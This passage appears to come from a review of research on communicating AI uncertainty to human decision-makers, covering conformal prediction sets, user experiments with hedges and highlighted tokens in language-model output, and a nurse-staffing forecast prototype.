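A developer could simply list every condition to which the model gives a probability above 10%. But a neural network's probabilities are often badly calibrated, so nobody would know how often such lists contained the right answer. Conformal prediction, which Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2005, lets the developer choose the coverage in advance and finds the cut-off that achieves it. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the common version, which works with any trained classifier:

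1. Set aside $n$ cases with known answers that the model did not see in training.
2. Give each case a score that is higher when the model did worse on it. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$ as the threshold $\hat\lambda$. Here $\alpha$ is the share of errors the developer will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up.
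4. For a new case $x$, work out the same score for every possible answer $y$ and keep each answer whose score is no higher than the threshold:

$$C(x) = \{\,y : 1 - p(y \mid x) \le \hat\lambda\,\}$$

With 99 held-out photographs and a target of 90%, the position is 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.85. The set then includes every condition with a probability of at least 15%. If the model assigns a new photograph probabilities of 50% for eczema, 30% for psoriasis and 12% for melanoma, the set is eczema and psoriasis. If it assigns another photograph a probability of 96% for ringworm, the set is just ringworm.

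The new photograph also has a score for its right condition, although that score is still unknown. If the photograph comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In that case it is no higher than the threshold, and the set contains the right condition.

The $n+1$ in the formula matters most when there are few held-out cases. With ten cases, the ninth smallest score would give only 82% coverage (9/11), so the formula uses the tenth. With fewer than nine, no score is high enough to guarantee 90%, and the set must include every condition.

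None of this requires a good model. A poor one can reach 90% coverage too, but its sets will be long.

### Where the guarantee stops

The argument about ranks assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the held-out cases and the new one is equally likely. The guaranteed coverage is also an average over new cases and over possible choices of held-out cases. With 99 held-out cases, a clinic's actual coverage will typically be within about three percentage points of 90%. A hundred times as many held-out cases would make this variation ten times smaller.

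Prediction sets can reach 90% coverage on average and still be nearly useless for one group. Suppose that a clinic sees 900 patients with light skin and 100 with dark skin, and the model learned mostly from photographs of light skin. If the sets contain the right condition for 855 of the first group and 45 of the second, overall coverage is 900 out of 1,000, the promised 90%. But coverage is 95% for patients with light skin and 45% for those with dark skin. The clinic could calculate a separate threshold for each group if it had enough held-out cases from both. It can't guarantee 90% coverage for each individual patient without assumptions about how the data arise. Hullman and colleagues note that some applied papers nevertheless describe these sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty.

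*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) examines the same problem with datasets of plants and animals in which many species are rare. One of its simulated users is an expert who always picks the right species if the set contains it. This expert's accuracy on each species equals the coverage for that species, so even this expert does badly on a rare plant that the sets often leave out.

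Distribution shift breaks the guarantee more directly. If patients start sending blurrier photographs, the model will tend to give the right condition a lower probability, and the scores will rise. If only 70 of every 100 new scores are then below 0.85, coverage has fallen to 70%, while the doctor's screen still shows 90%. Some methods adjust the threshold after each error, but they work only if the right answers become available soon enough.

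Even when a set has valid coverage, it doesn't show which of its conditions is most likely, so it doesn't help the doctor choose between eczema and psoriasis. Hullman and colleagues point out that a decision-maker can find the best action by combining a calibrated probability with how harmful each error would be, whereas the best use of a set is not well defined. A doctor might form her own opinion and check whether it is in the set, or she might consider only the conditions in the set. A set suits a cautious doctor who wants a treatment that would be acceptable for every condition in it.

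### Sets of varying length against sets of three

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), Cresswell, Sui and colleagues ran a preregistered trial to test whether people benefit from the varying length of conformal sets. They recruited 450 online participants, 50 for each combination of three tasks and three conditions: no help, the model's three most probable answers, or a conformal set. They calibrated the conformal sets to have about the same coverage as the sets of three. Participants knew the coverage, practised on 20 examples and saw the right answer after each decision.

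| Task | Possible answers | Coverage, three answers / conformal | Average length of conformal set | Advantage of conformal sets in accuracy (Cohen's $d$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds | 20 | 95.0% / 94.1% | 1.68 | 0.5 |
| Naming the emotion in a Reddit comment | 10 | 94.4% / 91.8% | 2.49 | 0.4 |
| Classifying a name in a Wikipedia sentence | 10 | 98.3% / 98.2% | 1.82 | 0.7 |

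Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread between participants, and values around 0.5 usually count as medium. All three advantages were statistically significant. In the emotion task, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with sets of three. Compared with no help, conformal sets had a large effect in every task ($d$ of 0.8 to 1.0). They made people significantly faster only in the task with names.

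The gain came mostly from sets with a single answer. Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotion task with 50 new people and a less efficient method. The average set length rose from 2.49 to 2.77, and accuracy fell to 56.9%. People did about equally well on sets of the same length in both versions, but the less efficient method produced fewer one-answer sets, where they did best.

This finding complicates the comparison with sets of three. Participants saw neither the model's probabilities nor its ranking of the answers, so they knew its top answer only when a set contained a single answer. With a set of three, someone who had no idea what emotion a comment expressed could only guess. The trial is good evidence that sets of varying length are more useful than unranked sets of three, but it doesn't establish that either is more useful than the model's top answer alone.

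The model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time on emotions and 91.1% on names, which was more accurate than people with conformal sets on both tasks. These people achieved human augmentation, meaning they did better than people without help, but they would have been more accurate if they could have seen the model's top answer every time and copied it. On photographs, people without help were already more accurate than the model, which was right 83.3% of the time, and people with conformal sets did better still, which is complementarity.

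In the experiment with photographs, the model was poor at recognising bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and cellphones. People with conformal sets tended to do worse on these objects than people without help. They could not have learned of the model's weakness from the average coverage of 94%.

### Sets against probabilities

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared prediction sets with stronger alternatives. This team, which is different from the Zhang and colleagues who ran the census experiment, divided 600 online participants into four equal groups. One group had no help, one saw the model's best answer with its probability, one saw the ten best answers with their probabilities, and one saw a conformal set designed for 95% coverage, ordered by confidence but without probabilities.

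Each participant labelled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 searchable labels. Four photographs were ordinary, and the other 12 were out-of-distribution because the researchers had added heavy blur, snow or frost, which the model had not been calibrated for. They called a photograph hard if the model gave the right label a probability below about 49%, and they also balanced shorter and longer prediction sets.

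| Photographs | Average length of set | Best answer | Ten best answers | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, shorter sets | 8.0 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Corrupted, easy | 16.6 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Corrupted, hard, shorter sets | 30.1 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Corrupted, hard, longer sets | 90.8 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

The last three columns show participants' accuracy as estimated by a statistical model. On easy photographs, conformal sets did no better than the simpler displays and sometimes did worse. On hard, corrupted photographs, they did better than both simpler displays, but their advantage over no help depended on the length of the sets. Shorter sets nearly doubled accuracy from the 23.6% that people reached without help. Where the sets were longer, with about 90 labels, they did not improve on the 52.2% that people reached without help, and the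 other two displays lowered accuracy.

The advantage on hard photographs comes partly from how the researchers defined "hard". They called a photograph hard if the model gave the right label a low probability, so the model's best answer was bound to be wrong for many hard photographs. Among the corrupted, hard photographs with shorter sets, the best answer was never right, the ten best answers included the right label 60% of the time, and the conformal sets included it 90% of the time. People's accuracy rose in the same order. A clinic couldn't switch to conformal sets only for photographs that are hard in this sense, because it would need to know the right answers first. But it could check the length of each set and withhold very long ones, as Zhang and colleagues suggest for hard images of this kind.

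Across all the photographs, people were right 41% of the time without help, 63% with the best answer, 64% with the ten best and 66% with conformal sets. Accuracy was therefore about two or three percentage points higher with conformal sets than with a display with probabilities, but three quarters of the photographs were corrupted and half were hard. With mostly ordinary photographs, people could easily do worse with conformal sets. The high coverage on corrupted photographs was partly luck, since the guarantee no longer applied. The method produced much longer sets for these photographs, and coverage in other samples of corrupted photographs was around 80%.

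These results are compatible with those of Cresswell and colleagues, whose participants did better with conformal sets than with a display that did not show how sure the model was of any particular answer. Participants in the image-labelling experiment could already see a probability, and replacing it with a set made little difference overall. The tasks may also help explain the different results, because a set of two answers out of ten is quicker to use than a set of 50 out of 1,000. Neither experiment compared conformal sets with a short ranked list with recalibrated probabilities, which is probably the strongest alternative a developer could offer.

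### Restricting people to the set

In both experiments, participants could choose an answer that wasn't in the set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested whether people do better when they can't, in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted noisy photographs from the dataset by Steyvers and colleagues into 16 categories. In the strict version, participants had to choose from the set. In the lenient version, they could also select "Other" and name a different category. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier alone was right 84.8% of the time.

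People were more accurate in the strict version at all the competitive levels of coverage. This makes sense if they are bad at recognising when a set omits the right answer. Suppose that 95 of 100 sets contain the right answer, and a participant goes outside the set ten times, but the right answer is missing from only three of those ten sets. She can gain at most three right answers and is certain to be wrong the other seven times.

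In the strict version, the best coverage level is the one at which people are most accurate, which need not be 90% or 95%. Higher coverage makes the sets longer and the choice harder, while lower coverage excludes the right answer more often. With 120 held-out photographs there are only 120 possible thresholds, but testing each one separately would take a great many answers.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez reduce the work by assuming counterfactual monotonicity, which means that someone who picks the right answer from a long set would also have picked it from any shorter set that still contained it. One success is then also evidence about every stricter threshold. Nobody can check this assumption directly, because a person who has already seen a photograph can't judge it afresh with a different set. But people in the experiment were more accurate on average with shorter sets, except on very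 easy photographs, which supports a weaker version of the assumption.

The obvious objection to the strict version is that the set can exclude a right answer that the person would have chosen. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, take up this objection against their own approach. They define counterfactual harm as a case in which a person decides correctly alone but would have been wrong with the system. If counterfactual monotonicity holds, the rate of harm is

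$$H = P(\text{person alone is right and the set excludes the right answer})$$

A developer can estimate the rate of harm before anyone uses the system, from people's unaided answers. Suppose a participant gets 76 of 100 photographs right alone. The sets exclude the right answer for eight photographs, including five that she would have gotten right, so the rate of harm is 5%. If the sets also help her correct 14 of her mistakes, her accuracy rises from 76% to 85%. A designer who looked only at accuracy would miss the five right answers she lost by using the sets.

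If we assume only the weaker version instead of counterfactual monotonicity, the rate of harm could be anywhere from 5% to 26%. The upper bound adds the 21% of cases that she gets wrong alone even though the set contains the right answer. It is this high because people can be as accurate as before on average but fail in different cases, and each new failure would count as harm.

Straitouri and colleagues then applied a method related to conformal prediction to find thresholds that keep the harm below a chosen limit. Using people's answers from two earlier studies, they found a trade-off between harm and accuracy.

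Restricting people to the prediction set could cause harm more often among professionals. The participants who did better under restriction saw only a photograph. A doctor who has felt the rash and asked about the patient's travels may have good reasons to choose a diagnosis outside the set, and the strict version would prevent her from doing so.

### When the person proposes the set

*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* reverses the order so that the person's knowledge enters first. The doctor proposes a set $H(x)$ of plausible conditions, and the model turns it into a final set $C(x)$ by removing some and adding others. The aim is to make the final set as short as possible on average under two conditions:

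$$P(Y \notin C(X) \mid Y \in H(X)) \le \varepsilon \qquad\qquad P(Y \in C(X) \mid Y \notin H(X)) \ge 1-\delta$$

The condition on the left limits counterfactual harm: when the doctor's set contains the right condition, the model may remove it in at most a share $\varepsilon$ of cases. The one on the right requires recovery, so that when the doctor has missed the right condition, the model adds it in at least a share $1-\delta$ of cases. The paper proves that the best set uses one score with two thresholds:

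$$C^*(x) = \{\,y : 1 - p(y \mid x) \le b^* \text{ if } y \in H(x), \text{ and } \le a^* \text{ if } y \notin H(x)\,\}$$

Suppose $b^*$ is 0.95 and $a^*$ is 0.60. A condition the doctor proposed stays in the set if the model gives it a probability of at least 5%, and a condition she didn't propose is added if it gets at least 40%. She proposes eczema and psoriasis, and the model gives 52% to eczema, 45% to melanoma and 3% to psoriasis. The final set is eczema and melanoma.

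To find the thresholds, the developer sorts past cases by whether the person's set contained the right answer, then applies the conformal procedure to each group. If the person rarely misses the right answer, there are few cases for calculating $a^*$, so the recovery threshold will be the less precise of the two.

The tests compared the combined sets with the original human sets and with ordinary conformal sets at similar coverage. Each cell in the table below gives coverage and average set length.

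| Source of the "human" set | Human set | Combined set | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two commonest labels for very noisy photographs | 80%, 2.00 | 90%, 1.49 | 91%, 1.65 |
| Commonest label for less noisy photographs | 93%, 1.00 | 98%, 1.43 | 98%, 2.27 |
| Top diagnosis from a rule-based system, refined with GPT-5 | 71%, 1.00 | 91%, 1.59 | 91%, 1.76 |
| The same diagnosis, refined with the weaker GPT-4o | 71%, 1.00 | 90%, 2.84 | 88%, 4.64 |

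The combined sets had higher coverage than the human sets and were shorter than the model's. The reduction in length was modest when the model was strong (about a tenth with GPT-5) and larger when it was weak.

No person took part in these tests, however. For the photographs, the researchers simulated the human by pooling several people's recorded labels. The medical records were synthetic, and the diagnoses came from the rule-based system that accompanied them. In a further test on predicting crime rates, the researchers simulated human estimates by adding random noise to the right answers. The results show that a second source of information can shorten a set, but not whether a doctor would propose sensible sets or what she would do with the set she got back.

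The doctor might well change what she proposes. If she learns that the model usually adds the right answers she misses, she may stop thinking of alternatives. The paper calls this human-to-AI adaptation and offers a version of the method that adjusts the thresholds after every case. When the model removes a right answer, $b$ rises, so that more of her suggestions are kept; when it keeps one, $b$ falls slightly. The error rates approach their targets over time, however her behaviour changes. But this version requires the right answer after each case, and it controls only the sets, not the quality of her suggestions. If she becomes careless, the model still recovers the promised share of the right answers she misses, but she misses more of them.

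### Live use

The same group later tested an extended version with real participants. In *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people online to count shapes in a cluttered image, 20 times each. The participant saw the image for one second and gave a range of three consecutive numbers. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received a noisy copy of the image, and the method turned the model's probabilities into a prediction set. The participant then looked again for half a second, revised the range, saw an updated set and gave a final range.

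The researchers randomly assigned participants to three settings. Setting A allowed the model to drop up to 5% of the correct answers that people had given and to miss up to 50% of those they had not given. Setting B raised the limit on dropped answers to 30%, and setting C raised the limit on missed answers to 70%.

The sets clearly influenced people. In setting A, participants who started with the right number in their range abandoned it 5.1% of the time when the model's sets included it and 35.3% when a set left it out. In setting B, participants who started without the right number found it 35.8% of the time when the model supplied it and 6.4% when it didn't. Some of these differences may be due to the images, since a picture that misled the model could also have confused people. Comparing settings avoids this problem because assignment was random. People abandoned right answers more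 often in B than in A, and recovered from wrong ones more often in A than in C.

Noorani and colleagues conclude that the two limits can be used to influence people's decisions. This is a reasonable reading, but with about 17 people per setting, the size of the effects is uncertain. In setting B, participants failed to adopt the right number in nearly two thirds of the cases where the model supplied it, so a guarantee about the set does not ensure a correct decision. Because every participant used some version of the method, the experiment can't show whether people counted better with it than they would have alone or with an ordinary conformal set.

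## Experiments with language models

In the shape-counting experiment, people saw the language model's output only as a list of numbers. Language models usually answer in paragraphs, and one answer can contain many claims. In an answer about food poisoning, a model might be reliable when it describes listeria in general but unreliable when it gives specific advice, and a single probability for the whole answer would hide the difference. A developer can instead show the uncertainty of individual words or steps in the argument, or have the model express its uncertainty in words, such as "I'm not sure, but...".

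Text also affects readers' confidence when nobody designed it to. A fluent explanation without hedges can sound reliable even when the answer is wrong.

### What readers take from the wording

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer, depending on the phrase that introduced it. They relied on it 96% of the time after "I am certain it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and never after "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's". They also relied on it 68% of the time after "I would answer it's", which doesn't indicate any level of confidence, the same rate as after "I'm fairly sure it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

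People clearly respond to hedges, but Moghaddam and Alipour report that deployed language models rarely hedge without prompting and are strongly overconfident when asked how confident they are. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a paper on how language models communicate risk, cites a 2023 study by Harsha and colleagues in which models' stated confidence in their explanations averaged 94%, regardless of how good the explanations were. It also cites Jackson and colleagues, who found that models explained probabilities less often when the scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious, which may be when users most need the explanation.

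*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well a model's explanations convey its confidence to readers. In the study, 301 people in the US read questions and a model's explanations of its answers, then estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible outputs. Participants never saw these probabilities.

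| Model | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

An AUC of 0.5 is chance, so readers were only slightly better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also tended to overestimate how often the models were right.

In a second experiment, the explanations described the model as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" and came in three lengths. Readers' estimates closely followed this wording and also rose with length, but the long explanations didn't help readers distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when readers saw only the answer and the statement of confidence.

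Each question appeared with every kind of wording, so readers could not infer the model's actual confidence from a hedge. Steyvers and colleagues therefore simulated accurate hedging by keeping only the responses where the wording happened to match that confidence. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than with the models' usual explanations. People who learned that the hedges were informative might respond to them more strongly than in this simulation.

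However, better estimates did not lead to better decisions. In the multiple-choice tasks, participants also chose an answer, and 82% of the time they picked the model's. When they picked a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. Most participants had no specialist knowledge, so learning that an answer was doubtful didn't help them find a better one. The participants in the census experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy had the same problem.

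Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's explanations don't match its confidence, but they did not test either. One is that developers train models on human preferences, and people prefer long, detailed explanations. The other is that a model that has already committed to an answer may produce whatever text best fits that answer.

The wording of a hedge can matter too. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment with 404 people. According to a summary in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on the model when it was wrong. An impersonal version, "there is an uncertainty, but...", was less effective. Relying less on wrong answers should raise accuracy, as long as people still accept the right ones.

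### Highlighting uncertain code

A hedge at the start of an answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. This is a particular problem in code, where one wrong character can break an otherwise correct program. Language models generate text in small pieces called tokens, and each token has a generation probability, which is how likely the model was to produce it at that point. A coding tool can easily highlight the tokens with low probabilities.

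Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested whether highlighting tokens in generated code helps programmers. They gave 30 programmers at a large technology company three short Python tasks, each with a faulty solution from Codex, a code-writing model that OpenAI offered in 2022. Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with low-probability tokens highlighted, and one with highlights from an "edit model", which marked the tokens a programmer was likely to change.

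| Highlights | Average time (limit of 10 minutes) | Tests passed | Highlighted tokens that programmers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 minutes | 38% | – |
| Low generation probability | 9.6 minutes | 30% | 26% |
| Edit model | 8.6 minutes | 50% | 65% |

Programmers were significantly faster with the edit model than with generation probabilities. The differences in tests passed were not statistically significant, although they look large and the group was small. Highlighting generation probabilities was no better than showing no highlights on any measure.

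A low generation probability means that the model could easily have written something else, which often has nothing to do with whether the code works. When a programmer names a new variable, for example, many names would do, so each has a low probability even though none is wrong. In one of the tasks, the main mistake was an extra "0" that the program added to every result. The edit model highlighted only that "0", while the highlights based on generation probability fell on ordinary words such as "if" and "return" that were correct.

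The edit model had a large advantage, though. Vasconcelos and colleagues built it by asking other programmers to fix the same three solutions, and they highlighted whatever at least four out of six had changed. A coding tool has no such corrections for code it has just written. The researchers propose training a general edit model on records of how programmers change suggested code, but such a model would make more mistakes. Their experiment therefore shows that highlights can help if they are in the right places, but it doesn't show that an existing tool can put them there.

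### Words, steps or the whole answer

Villavicencio and colleagues compared three levels of detail, which they call granularity. Their 192 participants, 48 in each group, were US adults recruited online who had used language models before and did not work in medicine. Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4o mini and could follow its links or search the web before deciding. The model was right on four questions and wrong on four.

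One group saw no uncertainty estimate. The output-level group saw a bar showing the model's own estimate of its uncertainty about the whole answer. The relation-level group saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty estimate. The token-level group saw words shaded red, with darker shades for lower generation probabilities. In the table, an asterisk marks a significant difference from the group with no estimate.

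| Uncertainty estimate | Agreed with the model | Searched the web | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 34.2% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Output level | 65.7% | No significant change | 4.09* | 61.7% |
| Relation level | 66.9% | 24.7%* | 3.96* | 64.6% |
| Token level | 73.0%* | No significant change | 4.16 | 64.8% |

None of the estimates made people significantly more accurate. The token-level marks raised agreement with the model's right answers from 82.7% to 88.6%, but also raised agreement with its wrong answers from 51.7% to 57.3%. Half the answers were wrong, so the benefit and the harm nearly cancelled out. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the marks gave people "local reassurance". This is plausible if most words had little shading, but the reassurance would be misplaced, because a model can easily generate a false sentence in which every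 word has a high probability.

The relation-level group searched the web less often and was less likely to click on links (31.8% compared with 55.7%). The size of the difference in clicking is uncertain, because the paper also gives separate rates of 11.8% for right answers and 20.4% for wrong ones, which can't average to 31.8%. Villavicencio and colleagues warn that people may have used the diagram instead of checking outside sources.

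This looks less worrying when the web searches are split by whether the model was right. People who saw the diagram searched on 33.9% of the questions that the model got wrong, about the same as the overall rate in the group with no estimate, but on only 15.7% of those it got right. In the group with no estimate, the search rate did not differ significantly between the two. Most of the drop in searches therefore seems to have come on questions where a search was less necessary, although this did not make the group more accurate.

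The output-level and relation-level estimates both lowered people's confidence in their own answers. That could be an improvement, because people without an estimate rated their confidence at 4.25 out of 5 but got about a third of the questions wrong. But a five-point scale doesn't show how confident they should have been.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of granularity, because each group's estimate was produced and displayed differently. The token-level group saw generation probabilities, while the other two saw estimates the model stated about itself. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this choice, arguing that each level needs its own method and display in practice. Their results are useful to a designer choosing between these three displays, but they don't establish that marking smaller pieces of text makes people agree more.

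The quality of the estimates may also have limited participants' accuracy. The researchers did not select answers with good estimates, because they wanted to test what current models produce. Some participants noticed that the model's certainty didn't always match the quality of its answers. The questions were hard even for people who checked the answers. One participant described verifying answers carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of them right.

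### Hedging in the right place

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) measured both the quality of a model's estimates and what people did with them. In the puzzle it used, a person sees a target pattern and tells a model which of 24 pieces to place. The person can't see the pieces, so she might ask for "the pink spiral piece" when two pieces fit that description. Uncertainty about which one she means is called referential uncertainty.

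The researchers first analysed recorded games in which GPT-4.1 placed the right piece 53% of the time. Its generation probabilities for the chosen pieces averaged 97%, which was far too confident. When they asked the model to state a probability for every piece, the average for the chosen piece fell to 55%, and calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.44 to 0.15. But the stated probabilities were hardly better at separating right placements from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.65 instead of 0.64.

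The stated probabilities responded well to errors caused by vague instructions and poorly to errors caused by look-alike pieces. When the researchers made the instructions vaguer, mistakes rose from 0% to 77% and the probabilities spread over many more pieces. When they added pieces that looked like the right one, mistakes rose from 19% to 50%, but the spread hardly changed. The model often moved its highest probability to a look-alike, and that probability stayed almost as high as before.

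Poelitz and colleagues then tested whether a model could use the spread to decide when to hedge, using GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The spread separated wrong placements from right ones only weakly, with an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.66. A rule that hedges whenever the spread is above its median would catch 57% to 68% of wrong placements, but it would also hedge on 41% to 48% of right ones. If 47 of 100 placements are wrong, and the rule hedges on 60% of those and 45% of the others, it hedges 52 times, on 28 wrong placements and 24 right ones. The chance of a mistake is then 54% when the model hedges, compared with 47% overall.

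The researchers showed recorded GPT-4.1 turns to 210 people in the UK, in five groups of about 42. Participants took the role of the person giving instructions and chose whether to accept each placement, undo it, ask the model to explain or verify it, or give a more specific instruction. The model was right on about 36% of the recorded turns.

| What participants saw | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements |
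|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong placements | 74% | 36% |
| The same description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, people couldn't tell right placements from wrong ones at all. The precise description helped considerably, even without an uncertainty estimate, because participants could compare the piece with what they had asked for. Precise descriptions are a strong alternative to hedging when people can recognise a mistake once they know exactly what the model did.

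Well-targeted hedges helped further, and people who saw them told right placements from wrong ones about as well as people who could see the board. But the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to hedge, and never hedged a right placement. Like the results with the edit model's highlights, this result shows what accurate targeting could achieve.

Only the hedges based on the model's own uncertainty could have been used in a real system. They did not significantly change how well people separated right from wrong placements, compared with the description alone, and the observed difference was toward worse separation. People accepted 49% of the right placements that received a hedge, while people who saw the same placements without a hedge accepted 87%. People accepted wrong placements that the rule missed slightly more often than they did without hedging (62% compared with 56%).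 They may have taken the lack of a hedge as a sign that the placement was right, although the difference is too small to be sure.

Given the study's low rate of correct placements, these acceptance rates imply that people responded correctly about 54% of the time with the model's hedges and 56% with the description alone. If the model had been right 53% of the time, as in the full set of recorded games, the same acceptance rates would give 55% and 62%. Unnecessary hedges do more harm when the model is right more often, because there are more correct placements for people to reject.

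This was a harsh test of hedging, because GPT-4.1's estimates were especially poor on the selected turns. The probability it stated for its chosen piece had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. Participants also judged recordings, so they never found out whether questioning the model would have corrected a mistake. In a live game, questioning a correct placement might take only a few seconds, while accepting a wrong one could spoil the puzzle.

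Models do better on factual questions. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results and finds that AUROC is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. Even so, in the paper's example, a model that is wrong on 25% of questions has to withhold over half of its right answers to reduce its error rate to 5%. If the model hedges instead of withholding answers, the reader still sees them but has to work out which of the many hedged answers are worth checking.

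### Whether newer models change the results

None of these experiments showed people output from a model released in 2026. Researchers collected the Codex solutions in June 2022, participants in the two question-answering experiments with named models saw answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o mini, and the puzzle study used recordings of GPT-4.1. The effects may be larger or smaller with current models.

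Poelitz and colleagues tested newer models without participants by replaying recorded turns with three models and counting how often each asked a clarifying question. On turns with images, GPT-4.1 asked 3.5% of the time, GPT-5 16.7% and GPT-5.5 6.2%. GPT-5 asked twice as often on turns where the original placement had been wrong (22.3%) as on those where it had been right (11.1%), but there was no significant difference when the researchers described the pieces in text instead of showing images. Later models were not consistently better at showing when they needed help, at least in this puzzle.

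Users may also have come to expect errors, in which case a warning adds less. Many participants in the medical experiment, including some who saw no uncertainty estimate, said they checked answers because they already knew that language models make mistakes.

The tasks also cover only a small part of what people ask language models to do. Devic and colleagues cite an analysis of real conversations in which 6.3% of requests were factual questions. To test hedges on summaries or plans, experimenters would have to decide what counts as a mistake and then find out whether a hedge helped anyone notice it.

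## Studies with professionals and working systems

Most participants in the experiments so far were online workers with no training in the task and little at stake. Professionals such as ward managers and radiologists know more, but have less time and must answer for their mistakes. Four kinds of study provide evidence about them. Interviews record what professionals think of uncertainty estimates. In prototype tests, researchers show a display to a small group and measure how they react. Retrospective tests use professionals' past decisions to calculate how a system that acted on the model's uncertainty would have performed. Prospective studies follow people who use a system on new cases.

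### A staffing forecast for nurses

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a prototype that forecasts how much care a hospital ward will need over the next 30 days and how many staff will be unexpectedly absent. They developed it with practitioners. For example, they grouped the hourly forecasts into early, late and night shifts after a design session with an experienced shift planner. Sixteen staff at one hospital then tried it, 12 of them ward managers or assistant ward managers and four registered nurses.

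Each participant used three versions of the forecast:

- a single line;
- the line inside a shaded band (a 95% prediction interval), with a note on how to read it;
- the line, the band and a comparison of last month's forecasts with what had actually happened.

The order of the first two was random, and the third always came last. Participants answered questions about the charts and rated their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 7. In the table, an F1 score of 1 means that a participant named all the right days and no others, and 0 means that the participant named none of the right days.

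| Version | Confidence | F1: days that need action | F1: days when forecast care demand is least uncertain | F1: days when forecast absences are most uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 5.00 | 0.96 | – | – |
| Line and band | 3.94 | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Line, band and past performance | 4.44 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

Confidence differed significantly between the versions (F(2, 21.36) = 5.68, p = .011), mainly because it was lower with the band than with the line alone. Confidence partly recovered in the third version, but the increase was not significant and could be due to practice. One participant said they felt a little more confident by the third time.

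Participants could read the forecast but not its uncertainty. When asked for the most uncertain day, they often picked the day when the uncertainty band reached its highest point instead of the day when it was widest. An explanatory note didn't fix this. Some participants also didn't see how to use the information, although one planner suggested scheduling spare staff on days when absences were hard to predict.

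Lower confidence is not necessarily harmful. A forecast for a date weeks away is uncertain, and a planner who sees only a line can easily forget that. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 pilot study, shows the danger of too much confidence. General practitioners judged skin lesions before and after seeing fictitious AI advice. When the advice was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points, while the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points. A warning that lowered their confidence would have been a useful correction.

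The nurses' and planners' frequent misreadings suggest that confusion caused at least part of the drop in confidence. A planner who understood the band would lose confidence only on days when it was wide. But participants rated their confidence only once per version, so the study can't distinguish a sensible correction from a general loss of confidence.

Rollwagen and colleagues also found no significant link between confidence and task performance (b = −1.41, p = .232), and conclude that confidence was not a reliable sign of decision quality. That is a strong conclusion for a study of 16 people, since the estimate is compatible with a clear negative link or a weak positive one. "Performance" here means reading charts correctly. Participants didn't change a roster in this part of the study, and the researchers drew the bands by hand to suit the questions, so the study can't show whether uncertainty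 estimates improve or worsen staffing. It does give good reason to check that professionals can read a display before testing whether it helps them.

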